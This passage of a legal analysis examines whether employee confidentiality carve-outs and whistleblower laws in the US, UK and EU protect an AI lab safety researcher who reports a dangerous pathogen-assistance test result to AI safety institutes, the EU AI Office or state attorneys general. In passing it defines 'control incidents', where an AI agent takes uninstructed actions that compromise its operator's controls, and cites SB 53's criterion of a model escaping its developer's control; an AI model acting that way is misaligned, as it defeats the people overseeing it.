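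The FRONTIER Act could help the researcher even without a section on whistleblowers. Saxena writes that it would require developers of the most capable models to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside reviews. A developer that then hid a dangerous test result from its reviewers might break federal law. In that case, a carve-out limited to violations of law would cover her report.

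Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help Trahan more than Obernolte. Grassley's bill has sponsors from both parties, so its supporters should be able to find a new lead sponsor if they need one.

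## Whether a carve-out covers reports to AI safety institutes

A carve-out that covers reports of dangers helps the safety researcher only if it also covers the people she wants to tell. The American and British AI safety institutes have staff who could check her pathogen result, but neither enforces any law, and many carve-outs cover only reports to bodies that do.

### The American institute

The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up after a 2023 executive order (NIST, 2024). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* describes an executive order from late September that directs federal departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".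 A carve-out that names CAISI almost certainly still covers CAISSI, because a court would treat them as the same body.

CAISSI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The researcher's result closely fits that focus. But none of the tasks on the page involves enforcing a law, and no known statute lets CAISSI demand a developer's documents or stop a release.

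CAISI's access to unreleased models depends on agreements with the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in 2024, which CAISI later renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. An employee may share whatever her employer has authorised under such an agreement, but that presumably excludes results her managers have decided to withhold.

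CAISI doesn't appear to have a channel for reports from insiders. Its page gives a contact only for journalists, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* is for people who want a job or a collaboration. The researcher would have to write to an official she knows or find a general address.

That official may no longer work at the Department of Commerce. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described a request that CAISSI officials report informally to a White House office. Such changes could matter if a carve-out covers only "agencies", because courts have held that some White House bodies, such as the National Security Council, are not agencies under freedom-of-information law. The meaning of "agencies" in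 a contract is a separate question, but a company could make a similar argument. A carve-out covering reports to "any government body or official" would avoid it.

### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When the government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, it said the Institute was not a regulator. Parliament has given the Institute no statutory powers, so it too relies on developers' cooperation. In 2025 the government signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that cover work with the Institute. NIST records that the Institute has also tested models jointly with its American counterpart. Like CAISSI, it has no known channel for reports from developers' employees.

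### Specimens A and B, word by word

Specimen A covers only reports to the SEC, so it does not cover reports to either institute. Specimen B is harder to judge because it has several parts, and a report must satisfy all of them.

| Words in Specimen B | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| "file a charge" | Very doubtful, as it has no procedure for charges | Very doubtful, for the same reason |
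| "federal, state or local" | Yes | Probably not |
| "agency" | Probably | Probably |
| "charged with enforcing any law" | Only if the whole Department of Commerce counts | Only if its whole department counts |

The researcher's best argument on the last row is that CAISI is legally part of the Department of Commerce, which enforces export controls. The company would reply that she wrote to a team of evaluators, while a separate bureau handles export controls. The company's argument is probably stronger, since people don't normally describe a testing laboratory by the powers of another office in the same department. A carve-out for "regulators" or "law enforcement" would be even harder to apply to her report, because NIST, which houses CAISI, calls itself a non-regulatory agency.

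### Two rules for reading lists

Courts have two old rules for lists of this kind, and a company could use both against the researcher.

Under the interpretive canon *expressio unius*, a list may exclude what it omits. If a carve-out names the SEC, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Department of Justice, the company can argue that the parties considered who should receive reports and left CAISI out. That argument is weaker if the list begins with "including". It is also weak if the agreement is older than the institute, because nobody could have deliberately left out a body that didn't exist.

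Under the second rule, general words are read in light of the specific words beside them. Lawyers call this *ejusdem generis* when the general words follow a list. In *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that an exemption for "seamen, railroad employees, or any other class of workers" engaged in interstate commerce covered only transport workers. By the same reasoning, "the SEC, the Department of Justice or any other agency" might cover only agencies that enforce laws. The rule also means that "state", when it appears between "federal" and "local", refers to a US state such as California rather than a country, so the word does not cover the United Kingdom's institute.

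Both rules only help a court work out what the parties meant, and a third rule favours the researcher. Courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, which here is the employer. She could also argue that a carve-out is meant to let staff talk to the government, and that a company that gives CAISI its unreleased models has little reason to object to the evaluators seeing one more test.

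An employee who reported to CAISSI would have a good chance of being covered by the wording "or any other agency". Specimen B is worse for her, because a judge who applied it to CAISSI would have to ignore the words "charged with enforcing any law", and courts try to give every word some effect. D. E. Shaw's carve-out is much better than either. Its general words follow only one specific word, "regulator", which gives a court little basis for reading them narrowly. They also include "national" agencies, so they probably cover the British institute too.

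### Filing a charge and taking part in an investigation

A carve-out can cover the recipient of a report but still exclude the report, because its verbs limit which actions it protects. For example, London's *The SEC is Serious about the Whistleblower Protection Rule. Don't Blow It!* offers employers a sample carve-out that protects the right to "file a charge or complaint" with an agency "charged with enforcement of any law" and to "participate in an investigation or proceeding conducted by such administrative agency".

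"Complaint" is a little better than "charge", since an ordinary letter can be a complaint. But a complaint usually asks an authority to act against someone, whereas the researcher wants evaluators to look at a model. An evaluation is arguably a kind of investigation, so the second phrase seems more promising. However, people participate in something already under way, and CAISSI doesn't yet know about the pathogen test. If it opened an evaluation after her first message and sent her questions, her answers might be covered while the first message remained a breach. "Such administrative agency" also again requires the agency to enforce a law.

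NIST formally investigates building collapses under a 2002 statute that lets it subpoena evidence, so an engineer who gave it documents about a collapse would easily fit the phrase. CAISI has no comparable statute for AI models. A drafter who wants the carve-out to include CAISI should use plainer verbs, such as "communicate with" and "give documents to".

### American statutes that might protect the report

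If the carve-out doesn't protect the researcher, she needs a statute that does, but no federal statute generally protects a private employee who reports an AI danger to CAISSI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers reports of securities fraud to a federal "regulatory or law enforcement agency", which CAISSI is not. Gitau and colleagues mention a law that makes it a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. That law wouldn't help the researcher, because an evaluator isn't a law enforcement officer and she has no offence to report. Even the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not cover her, because it also refers to regulatory and law enforcement agencies.

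Employees of federal contractors have more protection. The statute that Gitau and colleagues cite as a model for evaluators, 41 U.S.C. 4712, covers evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". But it protects only reports to certain recipients, including members of Congress, inspectors general and the federal employees who oversee the contract. CAISI's evaluators normally aren't among them. A testing agreement probably doesn't make a developer a contractor, since the government isn't buying anything, but a developer that sells its models to federal agencies may well be one.

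A researcher at such a company could send her result to an inspector general or a member of Congress and ask them to pass it to CAISSI. Congress may be getting better at handling such reports. Lau and colleagues describe a new House caucus on AI safety that has more than two dozen members and plans to assess the causes of AI malfunctions.

State law sometimes protects more reports. New York's whistleblower statute protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a "public body", which includes federal agencies whether or not they enforce laws. A New York researcher's report to CAISI is therefore probably protected from retaliation. She must usually try to notify her employer first, but not if she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows about the problem and won't fix it. California also protects some reports to a "federal authority".

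Because of these differences, Specimen C's phrase "only as permitted by law" may allow the report in New York and forbid it in a state with no such statute, even though both researchers signed the same wording.

### New federal bodies and guidance

In October 2026 the US government announced two initiatives on AI incidents, neither designed for insiders. The first is the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former SEC chairman. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the group will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and other failures, and report within 120 days. President Trump's announcement describes a coordinating role and doesn't mention a channel for employees. TechRadar adds that the group's work could later move elsewhere, so a carve-out shouldn't depend on the group's name.

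The second is a set of voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says companies are to share information about "control incidents" and near-misses with CAISSI and a centre at the National Security Agency. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or controls. The pathogen test isn't a control incident, because the model did what the tester asked.

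The practices still give the researcher a modest argument. A company that follows them treats CAISSI as a proper recipient of safety reports, so it can less easily argue that "any other agency" was never meant to include CAISSI.

### British law on danger reports

British law protects reports of danger much more directly. If the researcher works in London for the developer's British subsidiary, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects certain disclosures that the researcher reasonably believes to be in the public interest. These include disclosures that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", even if nobody has broken a law or the danger is outside the United Kingdom.

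A developer could argue that an attack using its model is possible but not "likely". In *Kraus v Penumbra* (2003), an employment appeal tribunal held that a "likely" breach of a legal obligation had to be more than a possibility. The researcher could answer that people can be in danger before anyone attacks them, and that she needs only a reasonable belief that her information tends to show this. Her argument seems stronger, but it would be weaker if the test showed that the model only slightly improved what an untrained person could do.

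If her report is protected, section 43J of the Act makes any agreement with her employer void "in so far as it purports to preclude" her from making the report. Specimens A, B and C then make no difference to whether she may report. But "preclude" sounds narrower than "impede", the verb in Rule 21F-17(a). A duty to notify the employer makes a report harder without forbidding it, so section 43J might leave that duty in place. Britain has no equivalent of the SEC's penalties for a template's wording. However, the body that regulates solicitors in England and Wales has warned that it may discipline those who draft improper confidentiality agreements.

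Whether the report is protected also depends on who receives it. The government keeps a list of "prescribed persons", mostly regulators, each with a description of the matters it covers. The conditions are lighter for them than for other outsiders:

| Recipient | What the worker needs besides a qualifying subject |
|---|---|
| Her employer, or a lawyer who is advising her | Nothing more |
| A prescribed person | A reasonable belief that the matter is within its remit and that the information is substantially true |
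| Another outsider, in ordinary cases | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, no motive of personal gain, a reasonable decision to disclose, and one of three further grounds |
| Another outsider, in an exceptionally serious case | The same, without the further grounds |

The three grounds are that she has already told her employer or a prescribed person, that she reasonably expects retaliation if she tells them, or that no prescribed person covers the matter and she reasonably expects her employer to conceal or destroy evidence.

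The AI Security Institute was not on the list in 2025, and no later amendment is known to have added it. It is part of a minister's department, but the Act's separate rule for reports to ministers covers only workers at bodies with government-appointed members, and a private AI developer isn't one. The researcher therefore has to meet the conditions for reports to other outsiders.

She can probably take the result to the Institute. If she gave it to her managers herself, she has one of the three grounds. A tribunal would then ask whether going to the Institute was reasonable, considering who received the information, how serious the danger was and what the company had done about it. A confidential report to government specialists looks far more reasonable than a post on social media. She could also rely on the rule for exceptionally serious cases, but there the tribunal decides for itself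 how serious the matter was, so her reasonable belief that it was serious enough wouldn't be sufficient.

She could avoid some of this uncertainty by reporting to a member of the House of Commons instead, because MPs are prescribed persons for every matter on the list. Those matters include risks to the public from work activities, for which the Health and Safety Executive and local councils are also prescribed, though it is untested whether releasing an AI model counts. Ministers could settle the uncertainty about the Institute by adding it to the list by order, without a new Act of Parliament.

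A carve-out that allows reports to any government body also helps researchers in London. A researcher can make such a report without breaching her contract even if she doesn't meet the Act's conditions, although she must still meet them to claim protection from retaliation.

An employee in San Francisco needs the carve-out more than her colleague in Britain does. The British Act generally protects people who work in Great Britain, so it wouldn't cover her just because she emailed a British institute. The American immunity for trade secrets doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials either. She would depend almost entirely on her contract, which should therefore allow reports to "any government body in a country where the Company operates or offers its models, whether or not that body enforces any law".

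## Whether a carve-out covers reports to the EU AI Office

A carve-out for government bodies "in a country where the Company operates" may still not cover the EU AI Office, because the European Union isn't a country. That gap would be unfortunate because, unlike the American and British institutes, the AI Office enforces a law, and it has a reporting channel for people who work with AI developers.

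The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 88, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, and the Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office. The Commission can demand a developer's documents, evaluate a model, and request that the developer restrict the model's sale or withdraw it. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

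### The whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025 (Ancenys, 2025, *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool To Report AI Act Breaches*). It is for people with a professional connection to a company that the office supervises. These include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), and the Commission's guidance adds former employees (quoted in Creatives Unite, 2025, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*). They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. They don't have to give their names, and the office can ask them questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are.

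The office should confirm receipt within seven working days and decide within fourteen whether the matter falls within its powers. Pingen adds that the office should tell the whistleblower within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done. That is slow for the safety researcher, whose company plans to release its model shortly, though the office can act sooner.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, advised the Commission on the policies for the AI Office's whistleblowing tool. According to its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI says it can't verify how this works in practice.

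The Commission also has a complaints tool, which an employee could easily confuse with the whistleblower tool. Anyone may use the complaints tool, but they have to identify themselves. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, it covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a finished chatbot. The researcher should use the whistleblower tool.

The European Commission describes reports as covering "harmful practices or other violations" of the AI Act. AIWI quotes the Commission as also welcoming, at the launch, information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Under that broader wording, the researcher could submit her pathogen result without naming an article that her company had broken, but the wording does not determine whether the law would protect her.

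### Protection since August 2026

When the EU's whistleblower tool for the AI Act opened, the Commission warned that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement by reporting a breach of the Act had no legal protection against retaliation. The Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) noted that some reports were still protected because they also concerned product safety, consumer protection or privacy.

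Article 87 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The article, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, to reports of AI Act infringements and to the people who make them. A few days before 2 August, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended much of the AI Act, but Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows no change to Article 87, and no later change seems to have delayed the protection.

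Protection is less certain under national law. A directive instructs EU countries to pass their own laws, so a researcher in Paris normally relies on a French statute. In a guide to the directive for AI workers, Koivula and Koch write that every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025, but that a 2024 Commission report had found several of them deficient, including in the breaches they covered and their protection against retaliation. They also warn that some countries may be slow to extend their laws to cover breaches of the AI Act.

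The directive defines its scope partly through an annex that lists EU laws. The EU has amended the directive several times to cover newer laws, such as its 2022 rules on large digital platforms, but the consolidated text of December 2024 contains no such amendment for the AI Act. A national statute that copies the annex could therefore omit the AI Act. Ireland's statute reproduces the annex in a schedule (Department of Public Expenditure & Reform, *Protected Disclosures Act 2014*, 2022).

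A whistleblower can answer that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies throughout the EU without national legislation, and that national courts must interpret their own statutes in line with EU law as far as they can. This argument should usually be enough, but no court seems to have ruled on it yet.

### What the directive does to a confidentiality clause

To qualify for protection, a worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the directive's scope. She doesn't have to prove a breach, and she may report one that is "very likely to occur", which helps someone who learns of a release before it happens. Contractors, job applicants and former employees can also qualify.

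Article 10 of the EU Whistleblower Directive lets an employee report directly to an authority without first telling her employer. Article 6(4) protects reports to EU bodies under the same conditions, so she may also report directly to the AI Office. Koivula and Koch, who wrote before the AI Office's reporting tool opened, expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could refer the case to the EU. That advice may still suit someone in a country with a poorly drafted statute, but the national authority would probably have to pass a report about a general-purpose model to the Commission anyway.

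Article 21(2) is the most important provision for contracts. A person who reports in accordance with the directive "shall not be considered to have breached any restriction on disclosure of information" and incurs no liability for the report, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach being reported. The researcher could easily justify disclosing the test log and her managers' decision to release the model, but probably not the model's weights or her whole team's files. The directive also preserves legal professional privilege, so she should leave out the company's confidential legal advice.

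Under Article 24, no "agreement, policy, form or condition of employment" may waive or limit these rights. A duty to notify the employer before reporting limits the right to go directly to an authority, so it should be void. The British rule is narrower, voiding only terms that "preclude" a report. It is less clear whether Article 24 also voids a duty to notify the employer afterwards, but such a duty would undermine the confidentiality that the directive requires authorities to maintain.

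The directive has a rough counterpart to Rule 21F-17(a). Article 23 requires member states to penalise anyone who hinders or attempts to hinder reporting, and in France obstructing a report is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. A prosecutor could argue that making staff sign a ban on all outside reports is an attempt to hinder reporting. The SEC regularly penalises companies for the wording of a template agreement alone, but no European authority seems to have done so.

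### Trade secrets in EU law

The researcher's test log may contain trade secrets, which a 2016 EU directive protects. Under Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive, if a report meets that directive's conditions, disclosing a trade secret in it is also lawful under the trade secrets directive. The American immunity for disclosing trade secrets is narrower.

If her report doesn't qualify, she may be able to rely on Article 5 of the trade secrets directive, which protects a person who reveals "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. "Misconduct" might include a reckless but lawful release. However, Article 5 is a defence only to trade secret claims, so the company could still sue her for breach of contract. Koivula and Koch write that a whistleblower may disclose trade secrets only if doing so serves the public interest. They seem to merge Article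 5 with Article 21(7) of the whistleblower directive, which has no such test.

The company's secrets also have some protection after the report. National authorities may use them only to follow up on the report, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect confidential business information, including source code.

### When a danger is also a breach of the AI Act

The directive protects reports of breaches, but so far the researcher has known of no law that the release would break. If her company offers the model in the EU, the release may breach Article 55 of the AI Act. This article imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. The provider must test such a model adversarially, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents,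 and protect the model from theft. The Commission counts biological incidents among the systemic risks.

If the company releases the model without doing anything about the pathogen result, that looks like a failure to mitigate a systemic risk. The company might reply that it weighed the result and judged the remaining risk acceptable, since the act requires it to mitigate risks, not eliminate them. It could also say that it follows an approved code of practice, which Article 55 lets it use to demonstrate compliance. Even if the company persuaded the AI Office, the researcher would keep her protection as long as she had reasonable grounds for her belief when she reported.

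Other facts would make her position weaker:

| What the company does with the model | Does she have a breach to report? |
|---|---|
| Plans to release it in the EU with no safeguards against the danger | Probably |
| Adds safeguards that her tests show are easy to bypass | Probably |
| Adds safeguards that work, though she still thinks the release unwise | Probably not |
| Uses it only inside the company | Unclear |
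| Releases it only outside the EU | Probably not |

It is unclear whether the act covers a developer's internal use of a model. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, according to the provision reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. But Article 55 refers to risks that stem from a model's "development", which suggests that at least some of the provider's duties cover that earlier work. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether workers would be protected if they reported a risk that arises only from internal deployment.

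The researcher could also rely on the directive's definition of a breach, which includes lawful conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of EU rules. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* quotes Article 1 of the AI Act, which lists a high level of protection of health and safety among the Act's aims. On a broad reading, almost any dangerous release would therefore be a breach. A court would probably require something closer to evasion of a specific rule, such as a developer designing its biological tests so that they can't find anything.

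The AI Office's powers extend further than the directive's protection. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. If the evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can request mitigation measures. The office could therefore use a report about a danger that breaks no rule, and its launch invitation seemed to cover such reports. However, the directive alone wouldn't protect the person who sent one.

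National law may protect a worker who reports a danger that doesn't breach EU law. French law protects people who report a threat to the general interest, and Irish law includes health and safety matters among the "relevant wrongdoings" a worker may report, according to Mondaq's *Whistleblowing Update*. Ireland's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (Law Reform Commission, 2014) has a separate rule, section 7B, for disclosures to EU bodies. A researcher in Dublin should ask a lawyer whether section 7B covers such a danger, or whether she would do better to report to an Irish authority.

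### Specimens A, B and C

Specimen A covers only the SEC, so it doesn't cover the AI Office.

Specimen B does not cover reports to the AI Office, again because of the phrase "federal, state or local", which describes the American levels of government. Some people call the EU federal, but a drafter in San Francisco almost certainly did not have it in mind. Unlike the American institute, the AI Office is "charged with enforcing" a law, and reporting a breach to an enforcer is closer to filing a charge than writing to a team of evaluators is.

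Whether Specimen C covers a report to the AI Office depends on where the researcher works. If she works in Dublin or Paris, the law permits her to report an AI Act breach to the Office, so the contract does too. But the contract doesn't mention the EU Whistleblower Directive, so she has to know about it already.

D. E. Shaw's carve-out does better than all three because it covers "any regulator", which the AI Office clearly is.

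### An employee in Dublin or Paris

Suppose an American developer has its Dublin staff sign its American template, including Specimen B, and a researcher there reports a suspected breach of Article 55 to the AI Office. Specimen B probably doesn't cover her report, but this shouldn't matter in an Irish court. Any term that restricts the Irish act is void, according to Mondaq's *Truth Tellers and Health and Safety Update on New Protections for Whistleblowers*. If she suffers detriment, her employer must prove that it had a justified reason unrelated to her report. LegalGuide.ie's *Whistleblower Protection* explains that her damages may be up to 25 per cent lower if getting the wrongdoing investigated wasn't her main motive for reporting it.

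Her counterpart in Paris is in a similar position, because French law also voids terms that take away a whistleblower's rights.

The template may state that California law governs the agreement. AIWI describes EU protection as available to people "whose contracts are governed under EU law", which could worry a Dublin employee who found such a clause. Koivula and Koch write that people based in the EU are covered even with a non-EU contract. They seem to be right, because the EU's rules on choice of law don't let an employer use such a clause to remove the mandatory protections of the country where the employee habitually works.

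The outcome would be less predictable in an American court. The parent company may have granted the researcher shares under a separate agreement with its own confidentiality clause, and could sue her in California, where the court wouldn't be bound by the Irish act. American courts sometimes refuse to apply the law named in a contract when it conflicts with a fundamental policy of a place with a much stronger interest in the dispute. The researcher would have a good argument that Ireland is such a place, but she would have to make it from abroad. If the parent cancelled her shares instead of suing, she could claim in Ireland that this was retaliation, since the directive lists financial loss as an example.

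So the developer gains very little in Europe by leaving the AI Office out of its template, but the omission may still discourage reports, because an employee who reads "federal, state or local" has no reason to suspect that EU law overrides that limit.

### An employee in San Francisco

Now suppose the researcher works in San Francisco under a California-law contract and her company sells the model in the EU. AIWI confirms that she can use the tool. Her report may be as valuable as one from a researcher in Dublin, because the AI Act binds her employer in either case.

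EU law gives an employee in California a regulator that can act on her report and a promise to keep her identity confidential. According to AIWI, it doesn't protect her from retaliation. The EU's whistleblower directive doesn't expressly exclude people who work outside the EU, but she would have to bring a claim under a member state's statute, and a French or Irish court would rarely have jurisdiction over a dismissal in California. Her position could be different if she had an EU employment contract, for example because a Dublin office had sent her to California. Koivula and Koch think such a person is covered.

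A US court would start with her contract, and none of the three specimens clearly helps her. She could argue that "permitted by law" in Specimen C includes EU law. The company would reply that the parties chose California law and that the EU's protection doesn't extend to her. California's general whistleblower statute covers violations of federal, state and local law, so it doesn't cover a report that alleges only a breach of the AI Act. The trade secret immunity doesn't cover disclosures to the Commission's staff.

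Her lawyer could still argue on public policy grounds that a company which sells a product in Europe shouldn't be able to use a contract to hide a defect in it from the European regulator. Some judges might find this attractive. But courts have mostly looked to American law for the relevant policy, and no US court seems to have decided a case about a report to the AI Office. The company could sue her and might well win.

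AIWI rightly suggests that American insiders may get protection through the SEC's whistleblower programme if the company misled its shareholders. But an insider would have to report to the SEC as well as the AI Office. If she sent both the same test log, the company could still claim that sending it to the AI Office broke her contract.

Anonymity may be the researcher's best practical protection, though it is imperfect in a small team. Article 91 requires the Commission to specify what information it wants from a company. If it requested the log of one particular pathogen test, the company would know that somebody had talked. The researcher could use the secure inbox to suggest that the AI Office ask for all recent biological evaluations instead.

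A better carve-out could allow reports to "any public authority in a place where the Company operates or offers its models, including European Union bodies such as the AI Office", which would remove most of the contractual risk. A developer that sells its models in the EU already has to give the AI Office its technical documentation on request, so the clause would mostly affect information the developer had chosen to leave out of that documentation. This weakens the objection a developer might make, that the clause invites Californian employees to take its secrets to a foreign regulator.

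## Whether a carve-out covers reports to state attorneys general

The EU AI Office can act on a report from a safety researcher in San Francisco, but EU law won't protect the researcher. Reporting to a state attorney general may be safer. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can usually sue companies for deceiving consumers and for breaking many other state laws. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties under California's law.

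### What the three specimens allow

Specimen A covers only the SEC, so it doesn't cover an attorney general.

Specimen B's wording fits state attorneys general much better than it fits the AI safety institutes or the EU AI Office. An attorney general's office is a state body that enforces laws, and a court is unlikely to care whether the state calls it an agency or a department. The words "file a charge" are still a weakness. A letter accusing the company of breaking a statute is close enough to a charge, but a researcher who only describes a danger isn't accusing anyone. Specimen B probably still covers her, because people usually approach an attorney general by sending a complaint, and the drafter is very unlikely to have meant to exclude that.

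Specimen C lets her report if the law permits it, so she has to find out what her state's law says.

### Who may report under California's SB 53

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower provisions, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code (reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB53*), apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That month, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples. Other companies have probably passed that threshold since.

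The sections protect a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests models for help with pathogens clearly qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the term probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court could limit it to staff who deal specifically with catastrophic risks. Security engineers can reasonably argue that they qualify, because the Labor Code counts a theft of model weights that causes loss of property as a critical safety incident. Contractors generally have no protection, which is a serious gap because developers often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models.

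Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either with a notice in the workplace or with a yearly written notice that each employee acknowledges. If a company asks an employee to acknowledge the yearly notice, that is good evidence that it considers her covered.

A covered employee in California may report to the attorney general, a "federal authority", a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The statute doesn't define "federal authority". The Institute for Law & AI reads the term broadly but doubts that it includes members of Congress. The term probably includes the American AI safety institute, so she may not need to rely on Specimen B to report to it.

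The list leaves out California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports of safety incidents. These sections therefore don't protect an employee who reports a danger to that office without alleging a breach of law.

### One case above the threshold and one below it

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share value doesn't count as damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's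 or user's control.

Suppose the pathogen in the researcher's test spreads from person to person. One release could easily make more than 50 people seriously ill, and the model would have helped with a biological weapon. The company might answer that the help was not "expert-level", or that the information was publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, which SB 53 excludes. The researcher could reply that the model found and corrected the tester's mistakes, as a specialist would, and that no published paper does this. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that she is right, so the statute probably protects her report.

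Now suppose the model gives no useful help with pathogens but explains how to make just enough poison for the food at a party of 20. Every guest could die and the incident would still fall below the threshold. If ten people used the same instructions at ten parties, the model could contribute to 200 deaths, but in ten separate incidents. The researcher would be protected for reporting this danger only if she could reasonably foresee a larger attack, such as one on a hotel kitchen.

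The Institute worries that such a high and uncertain threshold will discourage reports. That seems likely, because an employee can test what a model is able to do but can't determine from the test whether an attack would injure 40 people or 60, which depends on how somebody uses the model.

### Reporting a breach of SB 53

A covered employee may also report a violation of SB 53 itself, no matter how many people it endangers. The researcher may have such a violation to report if her company is a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million.

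Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and comply with it. If the company promises in its framework not to release a model until safeguards block help with chemical weapons, releasing the model in the poison example without safeguards may break the law. This gives Californian employees much of what Luskin wants from Congress, a right to report that a company has ignored its own safety procedures. When it releases a model, the company must also publish a report summarising its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Leaving out the pathogen test would probably be a violation, but only once the model had been released. Before then, the researcher would do better to base a report on the danger itself.

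The Institute points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when an employee reports a danger that breaks no law. The office may still pass a covered employee's report to the federal government, presumably including the American AI safety institute, after considering any risks to trade secrets and public safety. California's public-records law doesn't apply to these reports, which partly addresses developers' concerns about their secrets. But SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to accept anonymous reports or to keep the employee's name from her employer.

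### California's ban on contracts that prevent reports

Section 1107.1 forbids a frontier developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. Like the SEC's rule, the section applies before anyone makes a report. If a developer gives the researcher a broad confidentiality clause with Specimen A as its only exception, the developer seems to break the law as soon as they sign. The word "enforce" means that the developer can't rely on an older agreement either.

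But "prevents" is narrower than "impede". Specimen C probably complies, because it allows whatever the law permits, even if that is hard to work out. A duty to notify the company before reporting is less certain to comply. The company could argue that notice delays a report without preventing it. The researcher could answer that courts must interpret SB 53 liberally in light of its purposes, and that it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, so the legislature evidently knew that people fear being identified. Her argument is reasonable, but the statute would be clearer if it explicitly banned notice duties.

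SB 53 doesn't give any official the role that the SEC plays under Rule 21F-17(a). Its penalties of up to $1 million apply to failures such as false statements and missing incident reports, and the Institute puts the penalty for violating the whistleblower protections at only $10,000. An employee's own lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent. If she shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. She can also ask for a temporary injunction, and the court must consider how the company's conduct might discourage other covered employees. She might be able to use this procedure to challenge a clause before she reports, but that would reveal her identity to the company.

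### California's general whistleblower law

An engineer outside the safety team who sees the pathogen result may not be a covered employee, but she can still use section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees in every industry. Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) allows her to report to any "government or law enforcement agency" if she has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of law. She could tell the attorney general that her company had published a false statement about the test, since SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 would not protect her if she reported only that the model was dangerous.

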